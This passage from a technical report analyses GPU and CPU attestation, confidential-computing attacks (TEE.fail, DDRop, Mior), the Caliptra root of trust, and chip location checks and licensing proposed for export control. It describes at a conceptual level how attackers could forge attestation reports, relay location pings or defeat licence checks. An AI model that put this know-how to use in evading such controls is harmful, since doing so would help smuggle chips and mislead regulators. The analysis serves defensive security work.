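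But suppliers also sell confidential computing as protection from the cloud provider. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, published ten months after TEE.fail, still describes prompts and model weights as protected "the entire time" they are on the processor, the GPU and the links between them. According to *πCreds* (2026), many companies now sell language-model services that run in confidential computing environments. The same paper accepts that stealing an attestation key through an interposer "completely invalidates" attestation. Some blockchain networks go further and admit any machine, anywhere, that presents a valid report, without knowing who operates it or checking who has access to the hardware.

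Guards at a data centre can keep interposers away from the hospital's server, but they can't stop someone from extracting a key from a server in a garage and using it to impersonate the hospital's. A verifier that accepts any certified Intel processor therefore depends on the physical security of all of them. The makers' answer works only if the verifier can identify which processors are physically secure.

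### Binding the reports together

Several designs now combine the two reports. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) puts the GPU's report inside the processor's report, so the processor signs both. *C8s* (2026) includes the GPU's evidence in a combined report for each server and works with either Intel or AMD processors.

This stops a dishonest operator from pairing a genuine processor report with a GPU report from elsewhere, if the software in the virtual machine checks that the GPU is its own. It does not stop TEE.fail, because someone with a stolen PCK can put a borrowed GPU report inside a forged processor report and sign the whole package.

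Binding in the opposite direction would help more. If the GPU signed a value that identified the virtual machine it was connected to, a report from an unrelated machine would no longer match. But an attacker with their own H100 could still connect it to an unprotected computer and forge the processor's report, so the data would leak.

The customer's network connection has a similar weakness. Attested TLS adds attestation to TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, so a customer can confirm that a protected machine is at the other end. In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reported that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden had tested seven ways of binding the attestation evidence to the connection. None prevented a relay attack in which the customer checks a genuine server but encrypts data to a malicious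 one. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes two constructions to prevent this kind of relay. Its premise is that a valid TLS identity and valid attestation evidence are not enough if they belong to different endpoints. Both would presumably still fail if an attacker stole the attestation key.

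### Proof of which site hosts a machine

After TEE.fail, some services began to check who has custody of a processor. Chuang and colleagues describe two approaches: proof that the machine is in a secure cloud facility, and a list of individual processors that the customer accepts. A key from a server in a garage fails the second check because the server's processor isn't on the list.

Some of the necessary evidence already exists. Intel suggests that owners identify the platform certificates of the machines they control. Rezabek and colleagues note that Google signs certificates for the virtual TPMs in its cloud, which links a virtual machine to Google's infrastructure. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse its own machines.

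*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that people often confuse custody of a server with memory encryption and attestation. An attestation report can show what software is running without showing who can open the server.

Network addresses are weaker evidence. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware* requires each virtual machine to keep sending its requests from the same IP address, which makes it harder to move a copy elsewhere. But an operator could forward another machine's traffic through that address.

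All of these methods shift trust to whoever runs the site. That may suit a hospital that already trusts its cloud provider's guards, but it doesn't help a developer whose model is on a customer's premises, because the customer is the adversary.

### Changes to memory encryption

The direct fix would be encryption that produces a different ciphertext on every write. Intel's original SGX, for personal computers, worked this way. Chuang and colleagues say Intel dropped it on servers to increase protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

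Intel told the researchers that it cannot change the encryption on existing processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* concludes that, as of 2026, waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic. In October 2026, Intel announced that it would drop SGX after its next Xeon generation, Diamond Rapids, and focus on TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Planned additions to TDX include better protection for connected devices and post-quantum cryptography.

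Some newer Xeons have an optional mode that adds a cryptographic integrity check. Intel recommends it against attacks like Battering RAM, which redirect memory accesses. The check should not stop TEE.fail's dictionary method, because a device that only records data makes no changes to detect.

AMD does sell physical protection in products other than its Epyc server processors. In November 2026 it announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips, which it designed to withstand "sophisticated physical attacks", according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*.

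### Attacks published in 2026

In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented an interposer, built from $159 of parts, that actively interferes with DDR5 memory. It makes the memory discard selected writes without alerting the processor, which then reads old data as if it were current. The old data still decrypts correctly, and the processor cannot check its age. Intel's 2025 notice had already credited the company Fortanix with reporting a potential attack that would use an interposer to replay old data.

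On TDX, the researchers used the missing writes to change the recorded measurement of a virtual machine they controlled. The processor then signed a valid report that identified their machine as a trusted one. An attacker can use this to get the false processor report that the GPU relay needs without stealing a key. The attack works even with Intel's optional integrity check switched on.

In TDX's default mode, the team could also read another customer's virtual machine. They switched the virtual machine into debugging mode, copied its memory and restored its original settings, which left its attestation status unchanged. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, but DDRop's runs at full speed.

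DDRop also weakens proof of site as a defence. An attacker needs only a brief visit to install the interposer, and can then run the attack entirely in software. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that a technician could install it, someone could tamper with the modules during shipping, or a government could compel access. In each case, a certificate showing that the server is in a reputable data centre would still be accurate.

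Two other attacks on AMD processors need no interposer at all:

- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) uses software alone to extract the root secret behind the attestation keys of Epyc Milan processors, which belong to the Zen 3 generation.
- XCA's *Mior* (2026) lets a malicious host redirect the security processor's memory accesses to a device under the attacker's control. The attacker can then read and change a protected virtual machine's memory, or forge valid attestation reports.

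An administrator who controls a server's software could attempt either of these attacks remotely, so the argument that physical attacks are out of scope does not cover them. If the verifier accepts both AMD and Intel reports, a false AMD report would work for the GPU relay just as well as a false Intel one.

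## Caliptra: an open root of trust built into the chip

Caliptra is a root of trust that companies can build into their own data-centre chips. Anyone can read its specification, firmware and circuit design. It is the main public alternative to the security processors that AMD and Nvidia designed in private.

Security Boulevard's *Open Compute Project Unveils Caliptra, a Silicon Root-of-Trust* (2022) reported that the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs, released version 0.5 of the Caliptra specification that October. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded Caliptra, and the CHIPS Alliance now hosts its code. According to the CHIPS Alliance conference presentation *Caliptra* (2025), the four founders make up the committee that decides major technical issues by a three-quarters vote.

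In version 1, the chip's own startup code loads Caliptra's firmware, and Caliptra mainly keeps measurements and signs reports. Version 2 adds a "subsystem" mode, in which Caliptra also controls which firmware the rest of the chip may run.

### How Caliptra stores the device secret

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification (version 2.1, working draft) describes a device secret that the chip's fuses hold only in encrypted form. At each full power-on, the hardware decrypts the secret, derives the first keys from it and erases the decrypted copy. Firmware never has access to the secret. The derived keys stay in a locked store, where code can use them but not read them.

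This encryption would help against the ion-beam attack on the RP2350, because an image of the fuses would show only the encrypted value. Zonenberg and colleagues recommended this kind of defence.

But the decryption key is part of the circuit design, so every chip of the same model shares it. CHIPS Alliance expects attackers to extract shared keys like this by destroying a chip, and advises treating them as worthless within "a number of quarters". Once attackers have the key, they only have to read the fuses of each new target.

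### How each stage gets its keys

Caliptra derives its keys with DICE. The specification calls the device key IDevID. The chip's manufacturer certifies it, and each later key has a certificate from the one before:

| Key | What Caliptra adds at this stage | What the key signs |
|---|---|---|
| Device key (IDevID) | The device secret | The owner-stage certificate |
| Owner-stage key (LDevID) | A random value that the owner can program | The first firmware's certificate |
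| First firmware's key | A hash of that firmware, the debug state and the owner's public key | The main firmware's certificate |
| Main firmware's key | A hash of the main firmware | Certificates for the attestation keys |
| Attestation keys | Measurements of the rest of the chip | Reports |

Each firmware stage passes the new secret to the next stage but not its own, so an attacker who takes over the main firmware cannot get the first firmware's key.

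The owner-stage key protects buyers if someone steals the device secret before delivery, for example by copying it at the factory. When the chip arrives, the owner programs a fresh random value into its fuses, registers the new owner-stage key, and from then on refuses any other key. The thief can still compute the device key but not the owner-stage key.

There are only two slots for random values, so a second-hand buyer may find both already used. More importantly, the method assumes the owner is honest. A developer whose model runs on a customer's machines gains nothing from it unless the developer registers the key before the customer gets the hardware.

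### Two signatures on the firmware

Both the chip's vendor and its owner, such as a cloud provider, sign Caliptra's firmware. The ROM checks it roughly as follows:

1. The ROM hashes the list of vendor keys that comes with the firmware and compares the result with a value in the fuses.
2. It checks that the vendor's chosen keys are on the list and that the fuses don't mark them as revoked.
3. It verifies the vendor's signatures and the owner's signatures.
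4. It compares the firmware's hash with the signed value.
5. It compares the firmware's security version with a counter in the fuses, and rejects the firmware if the version is too low.

Step 1 is the key check that Nvidia has not documented for the H100. Caliptra's specification also allows up to four elliptic-curve keys in the vendor list and lets the vendor revoke keys on chips it has already sold. Nvidia leaves open both the number of keys and whether they can be revoked.

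The fuses can also hold a hash of the owner's key, in which case the ROM rejects firmware that this owner has not signed. If those fuses are blank, the ROM accepts whatever owner key comes with the firmware. A verifier can still tell which key was used, because the first firmware's certificate records it.

A thief with a leaked vendor key cannot install malicious firmware on a cloud provider's chips without also having the provider's key, because the firmware needs a second signature. The second signature adds no protection against a dishonest owner, who can sign anything.

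### What Caliptra measures and reports

Caliptra measures its own firmware and settings, and stores measurements that other parts of the chip send it. It has 32 measurement registers. Some describe only the current firmware, while others build up a history because firmware can only extend them, as on the H100. If m is a new measurement and P is the register's value, then:

P(new) = H(P(old) || m)

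The history matters because Caliptra can update its firmware without a restart. Suppose version B has a known security hole. One chip goes from version A to C, and another goes from A to B to C. Both now run C and have the same current measurement, but only the second chip's history includes B. The verifier gets a log of the updates, recomputes the hashes from it and compares the result with the register.

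Malicious code in version B could alter measurements in ordinary memory, but it could not remove B from the register. But an intruder who exploits a bug in running firmware without installing an update would add nothing to the history, and the attack on DICE attestation used this gap.

Caliptra also depends on the rest of the chip to send truthful measurements. CHIPS Alliance lists false measurements as a threat but leaves the defence column blank. Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues pointed out in *Caliptra Security Assessment* (2023) that the first version of Caliptra could not measure the component that loaded its firmware, so they considered that component the real root of trust for measurement. Subsystem mode partly addresses this problem by putting Caliptra in charge of starting the chip's firmware.

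### What the threat model covers

CHIPS Alliance supplies the circuit design and the code, while the company that builds the chip is responsible for the physical layout, the fuses and any sensors. Protection against physical attacks therefore depends on both:

| Attack | In the threat model? | Caliptra's defence | What the chip maker must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution on the board | Yes | Root of trust inside the chip | Fuses that updatable code cannot read |
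| Fault injection | Yes | Repeated checks and random delays | Sensors for voltage and other conditions |
| Power analysis | Yes | Locked keys and decoy values | A layout that leaks less |
| Opening the chip | No | Encrypted device secret | Shielding over the fuses |

**Board-level substitution** is the attack Caliptra resists best, because there is no separate chip to replace with a counterfeit and altered firmware fails the signature checks. However, CHIPS Alliance concedes that someone with physical access can "trivially" block updates and recovery, wherever the designer puts those functions.

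Manufacturers can use a fuse setting to turn off the version check in step 5 if they prefer to leave it to an external security chip. A counterfeit of that chip could then let old firmware run. Caliptra includes the fuse setting in its measurements, so a verifier that checks the setting could refuse such a device.

The Caliptra specification cites the fault injection attack by Buhren and colleagues on AMD's processors as a warning, but makes countermeasures only a "strong recommendation". Caliptra's code relies on step counting and random delays to resist such attacks.

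Kisliakov and colleagues found gaps in these defences. The defences covered only functions that a programmer had marked, and only in the ROM. They also did not protect the processor's reads from fuses or registers. In one place, the code repeated a check after a fixed number of clock cycles, so an attacker who could time a fault to hit the first check could also time one to hit the second. The developers added a random delay there.

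The auditors compare adding such defences by hand to "whack-a-mole" and recommend building sensors into the silicon. Two chips running identical Caliptra code could therefore differ greatly in how well they withstand the same attack.

Power analysis infers a key from a chip's power use. CHIPS Alliance argues that doing this to Caliptra would take an extremely resourceful attacker, because Caliptra occupies less than a square millimetre of a large chip and the rest of the chip creates electrical noise.

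*Efficient CPA Attack on Hardware Implementation of ML-DSA*, by Karabulut and Azarderakhsh, describes an attack on Adams Bridge, the circuit that makes Caliptra's post-quantum signatures. They recovered secret keys from 10,000 recordings of the circuit's power use. They tested an early version of the design on an FPGA board, which is probably much less noisy than a working server chip, so the result doesn't show how hard the attack would be on a finished product. Caliptra 2 includes countermeasures, according to the analyst firm ABI Research.

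Caliptra's threat model excludes attacks that open the chip, although CHIPS Alliance wants chip makers to shield the fuses so that opening the chip to read them destroys it. It reasons that an attacker who destroys a chip to get its secret must then get a counterfeit into the supply chain to use the secret.

That argument is good when the owner is the victim and would notice a missing or dead chip, but much weaker when the owner is the attacker, because nobody else will know the chip no longer works.

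### The 2023 audit

Kisliakov and colleagues at the security firm NCC Group audited Caliptra's ROM and firmware for Microsoft in August and September 2023. Two consultants spent 30 person-days on the work. They reported 26 issues: none critical, two high, five medium, six low and 13 for information only. The developers fixed all but one informational item, whose risk they accepted.

The more serious of the two high-risk flaws was in the ROM. Caliptra shared a hashing circuit with the rest of the chip, and malicious code elsewhere on the chip could interfere with that circuit so that the ROM checked a clean firmware image but ran a malicious one. The other flaw could make Caliptra sign a report with a key that didn't match the accompanying certificate.

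The auditors praised Caliptra's use of Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors, such as the buffer overflow in the Tegra X1's ROM. They found only one memory-corruption problem, and its impact was low. But Rust lets programmers switch off its protection for marked blocks of code, and Caliptra had hundreds of these blocks, too many for the auditors to review in full.

### Flaws found in 2026

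CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-11835* describes a similar flaw in later ROM versions, 2.1.0 and 2.1.1, that lets an attacker change firmware after Caliptra verifies it but before Caliptra loads it. The attestation report still shows the hash of the original firmware. SLIMpro, the security processor in the counterfeit Cisco switches, failed in much the same way.

The attacker must first take over the firmware of another controller on the same chip, which helps explain the medium severity score of 5.7 out of 10 in OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026). The flaw is still serious for remote customers because the attestation report does not show it. It is unclear whether any chip on sale contains the affected ROM.

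Other flaws published in 2026 were less serious:

- CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-11836* concerns tokens that unlock a chip for debugging. Caliptra would accept a token for one device on another device with the same unlock key.
- OSV's *CVE-2026-7328* (2026) concerns commands that lacked a permission check, which an attacker could use to stop Caliptra from working.
- OSV's *CVE-2026-6458* (2026) concerns an encryption function whose integrity check could leave out the first blocks of a message.

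An early version of an AI tool found the missing permission check. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) describes the finished tool, in which several AI agents search a root of trust's code for flaws, challenge each other's findings and write tests to reproduce the flaws. Some of the researchers have worked on the projects they tested.

They first counted 34 security bugs that developers had already fixed since Caliptra's March 2026 firmware release. Only five had public vulnerability records. Using Google's Gemini 4 Argon model, the tool found 17 of the 34. It also found new problems, and maintainers confirmed 64 findings across Caliptra and two other open projects, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT.

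The figure of 64 is uncertain because some of its 37 findings from repeated scans of Caliptra's main firmware are duplicates, and because reviewers disagreed about what counts as a security bug. On the 56 findings that more than one person assessed, reviewers agreed only 51% of the time, no better than chance. One reviewer gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit a flaw on its own, and rejected more than half.

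These numbers don't show that Caliptra is less secure than a closed design, because nobody outside Nvidia can make the same count for the H100's FSP. Attackers can search Caliptra's public code too, and a scan of its main firmware cost between about $8 and $180, depending on the model. But secrecy did not protect Nvidia's TSEC, because two researchers defeated its hidden ROM by trial and error. Openness helps most if someone finds a flaw in the ROM or circuit before the factory makes the chip.

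### Which accelerators use Caliptra

MacDonald and colleagues list Caliptra among the open roots of trust now shipping in production. ABI Research reports that cloud providers are increasingly building it into their chips. The cryptographer Saarinen cites an AMD post from October 2024 titled "Integrating Project Caliptra into AMD's Product Lineup".

These statements cover companies and product ranges, so they do not establish whether a particular model of AMD's Instinct accelerators or Google's TPUs contains Caliptra. A customer would need the manufacturer's documentation for that model, including the Caliptra version, because a flaw in one version's ROM may not affect another.

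Nvidia helped found Caliptra, but its H100 and Blackwell GPUs start through Nvidia's own FSP. The H100 came out in 2022, the same year as Caliptra's 0.5 specification.

*Silicon-Level Sovereignty* (Rajwade, 2026) describes Google's own security chip, Titan, as the root of trust for the whole server in systems with the TPU v5p, one of Google's AI accelerators. Titan identifies the machine and measures its firmware and configuration. Google runs these servers in its own data centres, so it has less reason than Nvidia to worry about a customer replacing the chip. Titan gives less reassurance to a customer who distrusts Google, because Google makes the chip and controls the data centre.

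AMD's established on-die root of trust is the Secure Processor, which Buhren and colleagues defeated with a voltage attack in three generations of Epyc. If AMD replaces or supplements it with Caliptra, outsiders will be able to inspect more of the code. Resistance to the same attack would still depend on the sensors and power circuits that AMD builds around Caliptra.

### Signature algorithms in ROM

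A manufacturer can replace a leaked signing key if the chip has spare keys, but replacing the signature algorithm is much harder because the code that checks the first firmware is in ROM. If someone learned to forge signatures under that algorithm, every key that used it would be useless. An update with a better algorithm would not help, because the ROM would still accept a forged image at the next startup.

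Attestation has a similar problem because the factory certifies a device key for one algorithm, and the key lasts as long as the chip. An attacker who could compute private keys from public ones could forge attestation reports without touching any hardware.

A large quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. Caliptra 2 therefore lets the vendor and owner add a second, post-quantum signature to the elliptic-curve one. The ROM checks both, so a forger has to break two unrelated schemes. The choices differ greatly in size:

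| Scheme | Basis | Public key | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-384 | Elliptic curves | 96 bytes | 96 bytes |
| LMS | Hash functions | 48 bytes | 1,620 bytes |
| ML-DSA-87 | Lattices | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes |

LMS is a conservative choice because it relies only on a hash function, but each LMS key can sign only a limited number of times. The key is built from a tree of one-time keys, and using one of them twice can let an attacker forge signatures. Caliptra's trees have 15 levels, so each tree provides 2¹⁵ = 32,768 signatures. A vendor can have 32 trees, or about a million signatures in total. That is plenty for firmware releases but would be awkward for attestation, where a chip may sign reports constantly and would have to record which one-time keys it had used.

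ML-DSA has no such limit, and Caliptra 2 uses it alongside elliptic curves for both firmware and the certificates in its identity chain. *Adams Bridge Accelerator* (Bisheh-Niasar, Karabulut and colleagues, 2026) describes how one circuit handles both ML-DSA and ML-KEM, a post-quantum method for agreeing on encryption keys.

The signatures that Nvidia's Linux driver passes to the GPU, even for Rubin, are too short for LMS or ML-DSA-87, so the check that uses them is probably not post-quantum. Nvidia may have other protection that the driver does not handle.

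Mathematical weaknesses in current cryptography are now a concern alongside quantum computers. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found such weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased AI models. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which include ML-DSA. Both companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027.

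The statement names no algorithms, so it gives no basis for concluding that the signatures on GPU firmware are affected.

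## Location checks and licences that depend on the chip's key

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would try to combat smuggling by requiring "neoclouds" outside the US to use Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring software for data-centre GPUs. Neoclouds, which mainly rent GPU capacity to AI developers, will use the software to verify the identity and location of their GPUs for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls.

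A hospital uses attestation to decide whether to trust a rented GPU with its data, while an export regulator wants to know where the GPU is. The GPU's owner has the most reason to lie to the regulator about its location.

Fleet Intelligence had been largely optional until then, according to TechPowerUp. It already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

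### What Fleet Intelligence measures

The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. It collects data on power use, temperature, workload, errors and software versions, and sends the data to Nvidia's cloud service. The agent cannot change the server's settings, and Nvidia publishes its source code.

On newer GPUs, the software also uses attestation. NVIDIA says the agent sends the GPU's report to the company's Remote Attestation Service for checking, daily or on demand.

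Fleet Intelligence's attestation works only on Blackwell and Rubin GPUs. The H100 can sign attestation reports, but Fleet Intelligence monitors it without requesting them. Even on the newer GPUs, attestation works only on systems that are not in confidential computing mode, according to NVIDIA's installation notes.

The evidence of location is even weaker, because the documented location is whatever the operator enters. NVIDIA's *Grouping and Tagging* explains that each server belongs to a "compute zone", which represents a region or data centre. The operator names the zone in the agent's configuration and can edit the zone's GPS coordinates.

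Nvidia may have a better method. TechInformed relays a Reuters report that the company had developed software to estimate which country a chip is in, partly from the time it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. But the November announcement does not explain how Nvidia will verify location, and the release notes in NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence*, which run to version 1.6, list no such feature. Version 1.5 added measurements of network delay, but to monitor the service's own performance.

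### What an owner could falsify

The agent runs on a server that the owner controls, so how far an auditor can trust each piece of information depends on where it comes from:

| Information | Source | What a dishonest owner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Site and coordinates | The operator's own entry | A false entry |
| Network address | The server's connection | A way to forward traffic through the approved site |
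| Workload, temperature and errors | Software on the server | Altered software |
| GPU identity on Hopper and older | Software on the server | Altered software |
| GPU identity on Blackwell and Rubin | The GPU's signature | The GPU itself or a copy of its key |

Attestation stops an owner from reporting GPUs that don't exist or passing off one GPU as ten. It does not reveal that someone has moved a GPU to another country, because the key stays inside the GPU, which can still sign a truthful report. The owner would only have to forward that report through the approved site.

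Operators can also request an inventory report that Nvidia has digitally signed. The signature shows an auditor that Nvidia issued the report, but the operator may have entered the location it lists.

The requirement should still make smuggling harder. A dishonest owner has to keep up a consistent story for every missing GPU, and a GPU that stops reporting gives inspectors a reason to visit.

### The Chip Security Act

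A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would put location checks into law. Members introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* records the vote as 42 to 0.

Supporters then attached it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In July, Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's version was likely to include it. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that by 8 December the House's version included it and Congress was on track to pass the new export controls within days, though the measure was not yet law.

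A detailed version of the text is in U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June. Negotiators may have changed the wording since. Under the June text, the Commerce Department would have one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on every advanced data-centre AI chip that a company exports or transfers abroad. The mechanism has to allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. It could be any of these:

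- periodic inspections or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements from a US-headquartered company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all the chips
- "ping-based" location verification, in which the chip answers a message from a trusted server at a known place
- another method that Commerce finds convincing.

Commerce could therefore implement the law without any location check that uses the chip's key. If it chooses pings, it would have to rely mostly on the keys and processors already in chips, because the text does not direct it to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware.

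Under the June text, companies might have to report evidence that someone has disabled or spoofed a mechanism. Within two years, Commerce would have to assess stronger methods and estimate what it would cost an attacker to defeat them "at-scale". It could then take up to two more years to require any improvements.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to these long deadlines and to the word "periodic". Owners who know when inspectors are coming can move evidence off-site beforehand. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point about inspections is sound, because nothing in the June text requires them to be random or at short notice.

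### Measuring distance by signal delay

Ping-based verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server, often called a landmark, sends the GPU a nonce and starts a timer. The GPU signs the nonce and returns it. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature. If the round trip took time t, the distance d to whatever signed the nonce satisfies:

d ≤ c·t/2

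Here c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. The formula divides by two because the signal travels both ways.

Suppose an owner claims that a GPU is in Malaysia, near a landmark in Singapore, and the reply takes 10 milliseconds:

d ≤ 300,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,500 km

The southern tip of Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so the GPU cannot be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. A reply that took 20 milliseconds would place the GPU within 3,000 km, an area that includes much of southern China. That would not show that the GPU was in China, because a slow network could also cause the delay.

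An owner can make a GPU seem further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer. The method therefore resists a simple relay. If a computer in Malaysia forwarded the nonce to a GPU in China, the extra distance would add to the delay.

Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, so a verifier could use that lower speed to get a tighter limit of 1,000 km in the example. However, an owner might use a radio link, which is faster than fibre, so the speed of light is the safer choice.

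The GPU also has to sign much faster than the TPMs that Parno studied, because signing time raises the distance limit. If a GPU needs 4 of the 10 milliseconds to sign, the verifier might subtract them and reduce the limit to 900 km. But this assumes that nothing else can sign faster, and an ordinary computer with a copy of the key might need only a fraction of a millisecond.

In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Dorsey (2026) reports that developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s. This is good evidence that existing GPUs can answer fast enough to be useful, but it doesn't show how well the checks withstand an owner who tries to cheat.

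### When another machine answers with a copied key

The formula gives the maximum distance to whatever holds the key. An owner who copied a GPU's key could load it onto a cheap computer in Malaysia and ship the GPU to China. The computer would answer within 10 milliseconds, with a valid signature and a genuine certificate. One such computer could probably answer for thousands of missing GPUs.

The GPU in China would never need to contact Nvidia, so nobody would see the same identity in two places. An inspector might still find a server with no GPU in it.

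Any genuine chip's key is enough to forge an attestation report, but hiding a missing GPU requires that GPU's own key if the verifier keeps a list of the chips that should report to it. The owner also wants the GPU to work after its key is extracted, so they would need a method that doesn't destroy the chip, such as fault injection rather than an ion beam.

Firmware updates might help too, because the H100's attestation key changes with its firmware. An owner who had copied only that key would fail the check once the verifier required a new version, but a copy of the device key would still work.

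An older GPU's identity may be easier to separate from the GPU itself. If a location check on an A100 relied on the signature of the CEC1712 chip beside it, an owner might be able to leave that chip in Malaysia and send the rest of the card to China, provided the card would still start without it.

Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a GPU, because a Chinese company can rent one in Malaysia over the internet. US rules that took effect on 19 November 2026 address remote use separately. TechPowerUp reports that exporters now need a licence to ship advanced accelerators to any data centre that supplies large amounts of computing to companies in countries already barred from buying them.

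### Licences that firmware checks

A licence check would make a smuggled chip stop working, whereas a location check can only detect the smuggling. James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes a version called offline licensing, which manufacturers might be able to add to existing chips through a firmware update. The firmware disables the chip unless it has an up-to-date licence from a regulator, and the chip can check the licence without a network connection.

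Suppose licence number 17 lets one particular GPU run for 1,000 hours. The regulator signs it, and the GPU checks the signature with the regulator's public key. Petrie's design depends on three hardware features, each of which blocks an obvious way to cheat:

- **Firmware verification** stops the owner from installing firmware that skips the licence check.
- **Rollback protection** stops the owner from reinstalling genuine firmware from before the check existed.
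- **Secure non-volatile memory** lets the GPU remember that it has used licence 17, so the owner cannot load it again after a restart.

Petrie concludes from public documents that the H100 already has all three features. That may be right, but Nvidia has not documented rollback protection inside the GPU, and a counterfeit security chip would not enforce it.

The design should work even if the owner has complete control of the server's software, and it does not depend on keeping a key secret inside the GPU. Someone who read every fuse in an H100 could use what they found to check licences but not to create them. To cheat, the owner has to stop the GPU from checking licences, or obtain either the regulator's private key or Nvidia's firmware signing key.

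Petrie accepts that physical attacks could defeat the system, but argues that they might require expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. The point about expense now looks doubtful, because the voltage attack on AMD's security processor needed only cheap equipment. The point about repeatability is more convincing, because the researchers behind that attack had to find new settings for every processor.

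### Thousands of security blocks

Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a design meant to resist physical attacks as well. Each accelerator would contain thousands of independent "security blocks", so that disabling even a hundred would not let the chip run without a licence. In the main design, a block generates a random nonce and requires a licence signed for that nonce, which prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. Manufacturers could build the blocks from standard circuit components.

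This redundancy is meant to make ion-beam editing impractical. Even optimistically assuming that an attacker could alter a block in an hour, at $200 an hour, a chip with 1,000 blocks would take about six weeks of nonstop work and cost $200,000, more than another GPU would cost on the black market. Every edit would also risk ruining the chip.

Fault injection is harder to rule out, because blocks that share a power supply may all fail together. An old licence would also work if an attacker could make the blocks' random number generators repeat an old nonce.

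The blocks also have weaknesses that redundancy cannot fix. If they all accept licences signed with the same key, a thief with that key can unlock every block. A design error would be present in every block, and the manufacturer could not correct it after production.

The regulator also has to know which chip a nonce came from. Otherwise, the owner of a smuggled GPU could request a licence in the name of a legal one. The GPU could identify itself by signing the request with its device key, but the security of the licences would then still depend on device keys, because anyone who had copied a legal GPU's key could sign requests for a smuggled one.

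Petrie's second proposal requires new silicon, so it could not control GPUs already in use. It would also go well beyond the Chip Security Act, which does not call for off-switches.

### Tamper-detecting enclosures

An enclosure around a card or server could protect existing hardware. It would erase a key when its sensors detected drilling, cutting or opening. This would make it harder to replace a security chip, attach an interposer or disturb the power supply.

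IBM's 4758 shows that strong enclosures are possible, but it was a small module. An H100 in a server can use up to 700 watts, and an enclosure has to let that heat out without leaving a gap for an attacker's tools. It also has to let in power and data cables, allow repairs, and keep its sensors running on a battery when someone unplugs the server.

The H100's device key is in fuses, which an external enclosure can't simply erase. The enclosure would probably need its own key to erase, and the verifier would have to require signatures from both the enclosure and the GPU.

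No independent laboratory seems to have published a test of TamperSec's enclosure on a working accelerator, so its resistance to tampering, cost and rate of false alarms are unknown. False alarms matter commercially because a loose panel could take a server worth hundreds of thousands of dollars out of service.

### What an attack costs at scale

A regulator can tolerate the loss of a few GPUs more easily than the loss of 10,000. The cost of cheating on a large scale depends on how much of the work the attacker has to repeat. If developing an attack costs F, and applying it to one more GPU costs m, then for N GPUs:

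cost per GPU = F/N + m

The figures below are invented to show the pattern. They assume that each attack costs $1 million to develop or obtain:

| Attack | Cost of each extra GPU (m) | Cost per GPU for 100 | Cost per GPU for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the key from each chip | $1,000 | $11,000 | $1,100 |
| Fit a replacement part to each board | $100 | $10,100 | $200 |
| Install firmware signed with a leaked key | $1 | $10,001 | $101 |

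The three attacks cost about the same for 100 GPUs, but for 10,000 GPUs, copying keys costs more than ten times as much as using a leaked signing key.

The differences in time are larger. If copying a key took seven hours, roughly what the AMD attack needed on a new processor, copying the keys of 10,000 GPUs would take almost ten months at ten workbenches running nonstop. Fitting replacement parts at half an hour per board would take three weeks at the same benches, and a factory could mass-produce the parts. An operator could install new firmware on every GPU within hours.

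A leaked signing key can also spread beyond the first attacker. Once someone posts the altered firmware online, other owners can use it without paying for development, as they could with the driver that Nvidia accidentally released without the mining limit.

Attestation limits the damage from a leaked firmware signing key, because a remote verifier would detect that altered firmware's measurement is not on Nvidia's list. An offline licence check has no remote verifier, so altered firmware could leave the check out. Petrie's firmware proposal is therefore more vulnerable to such a leak than a location check is.

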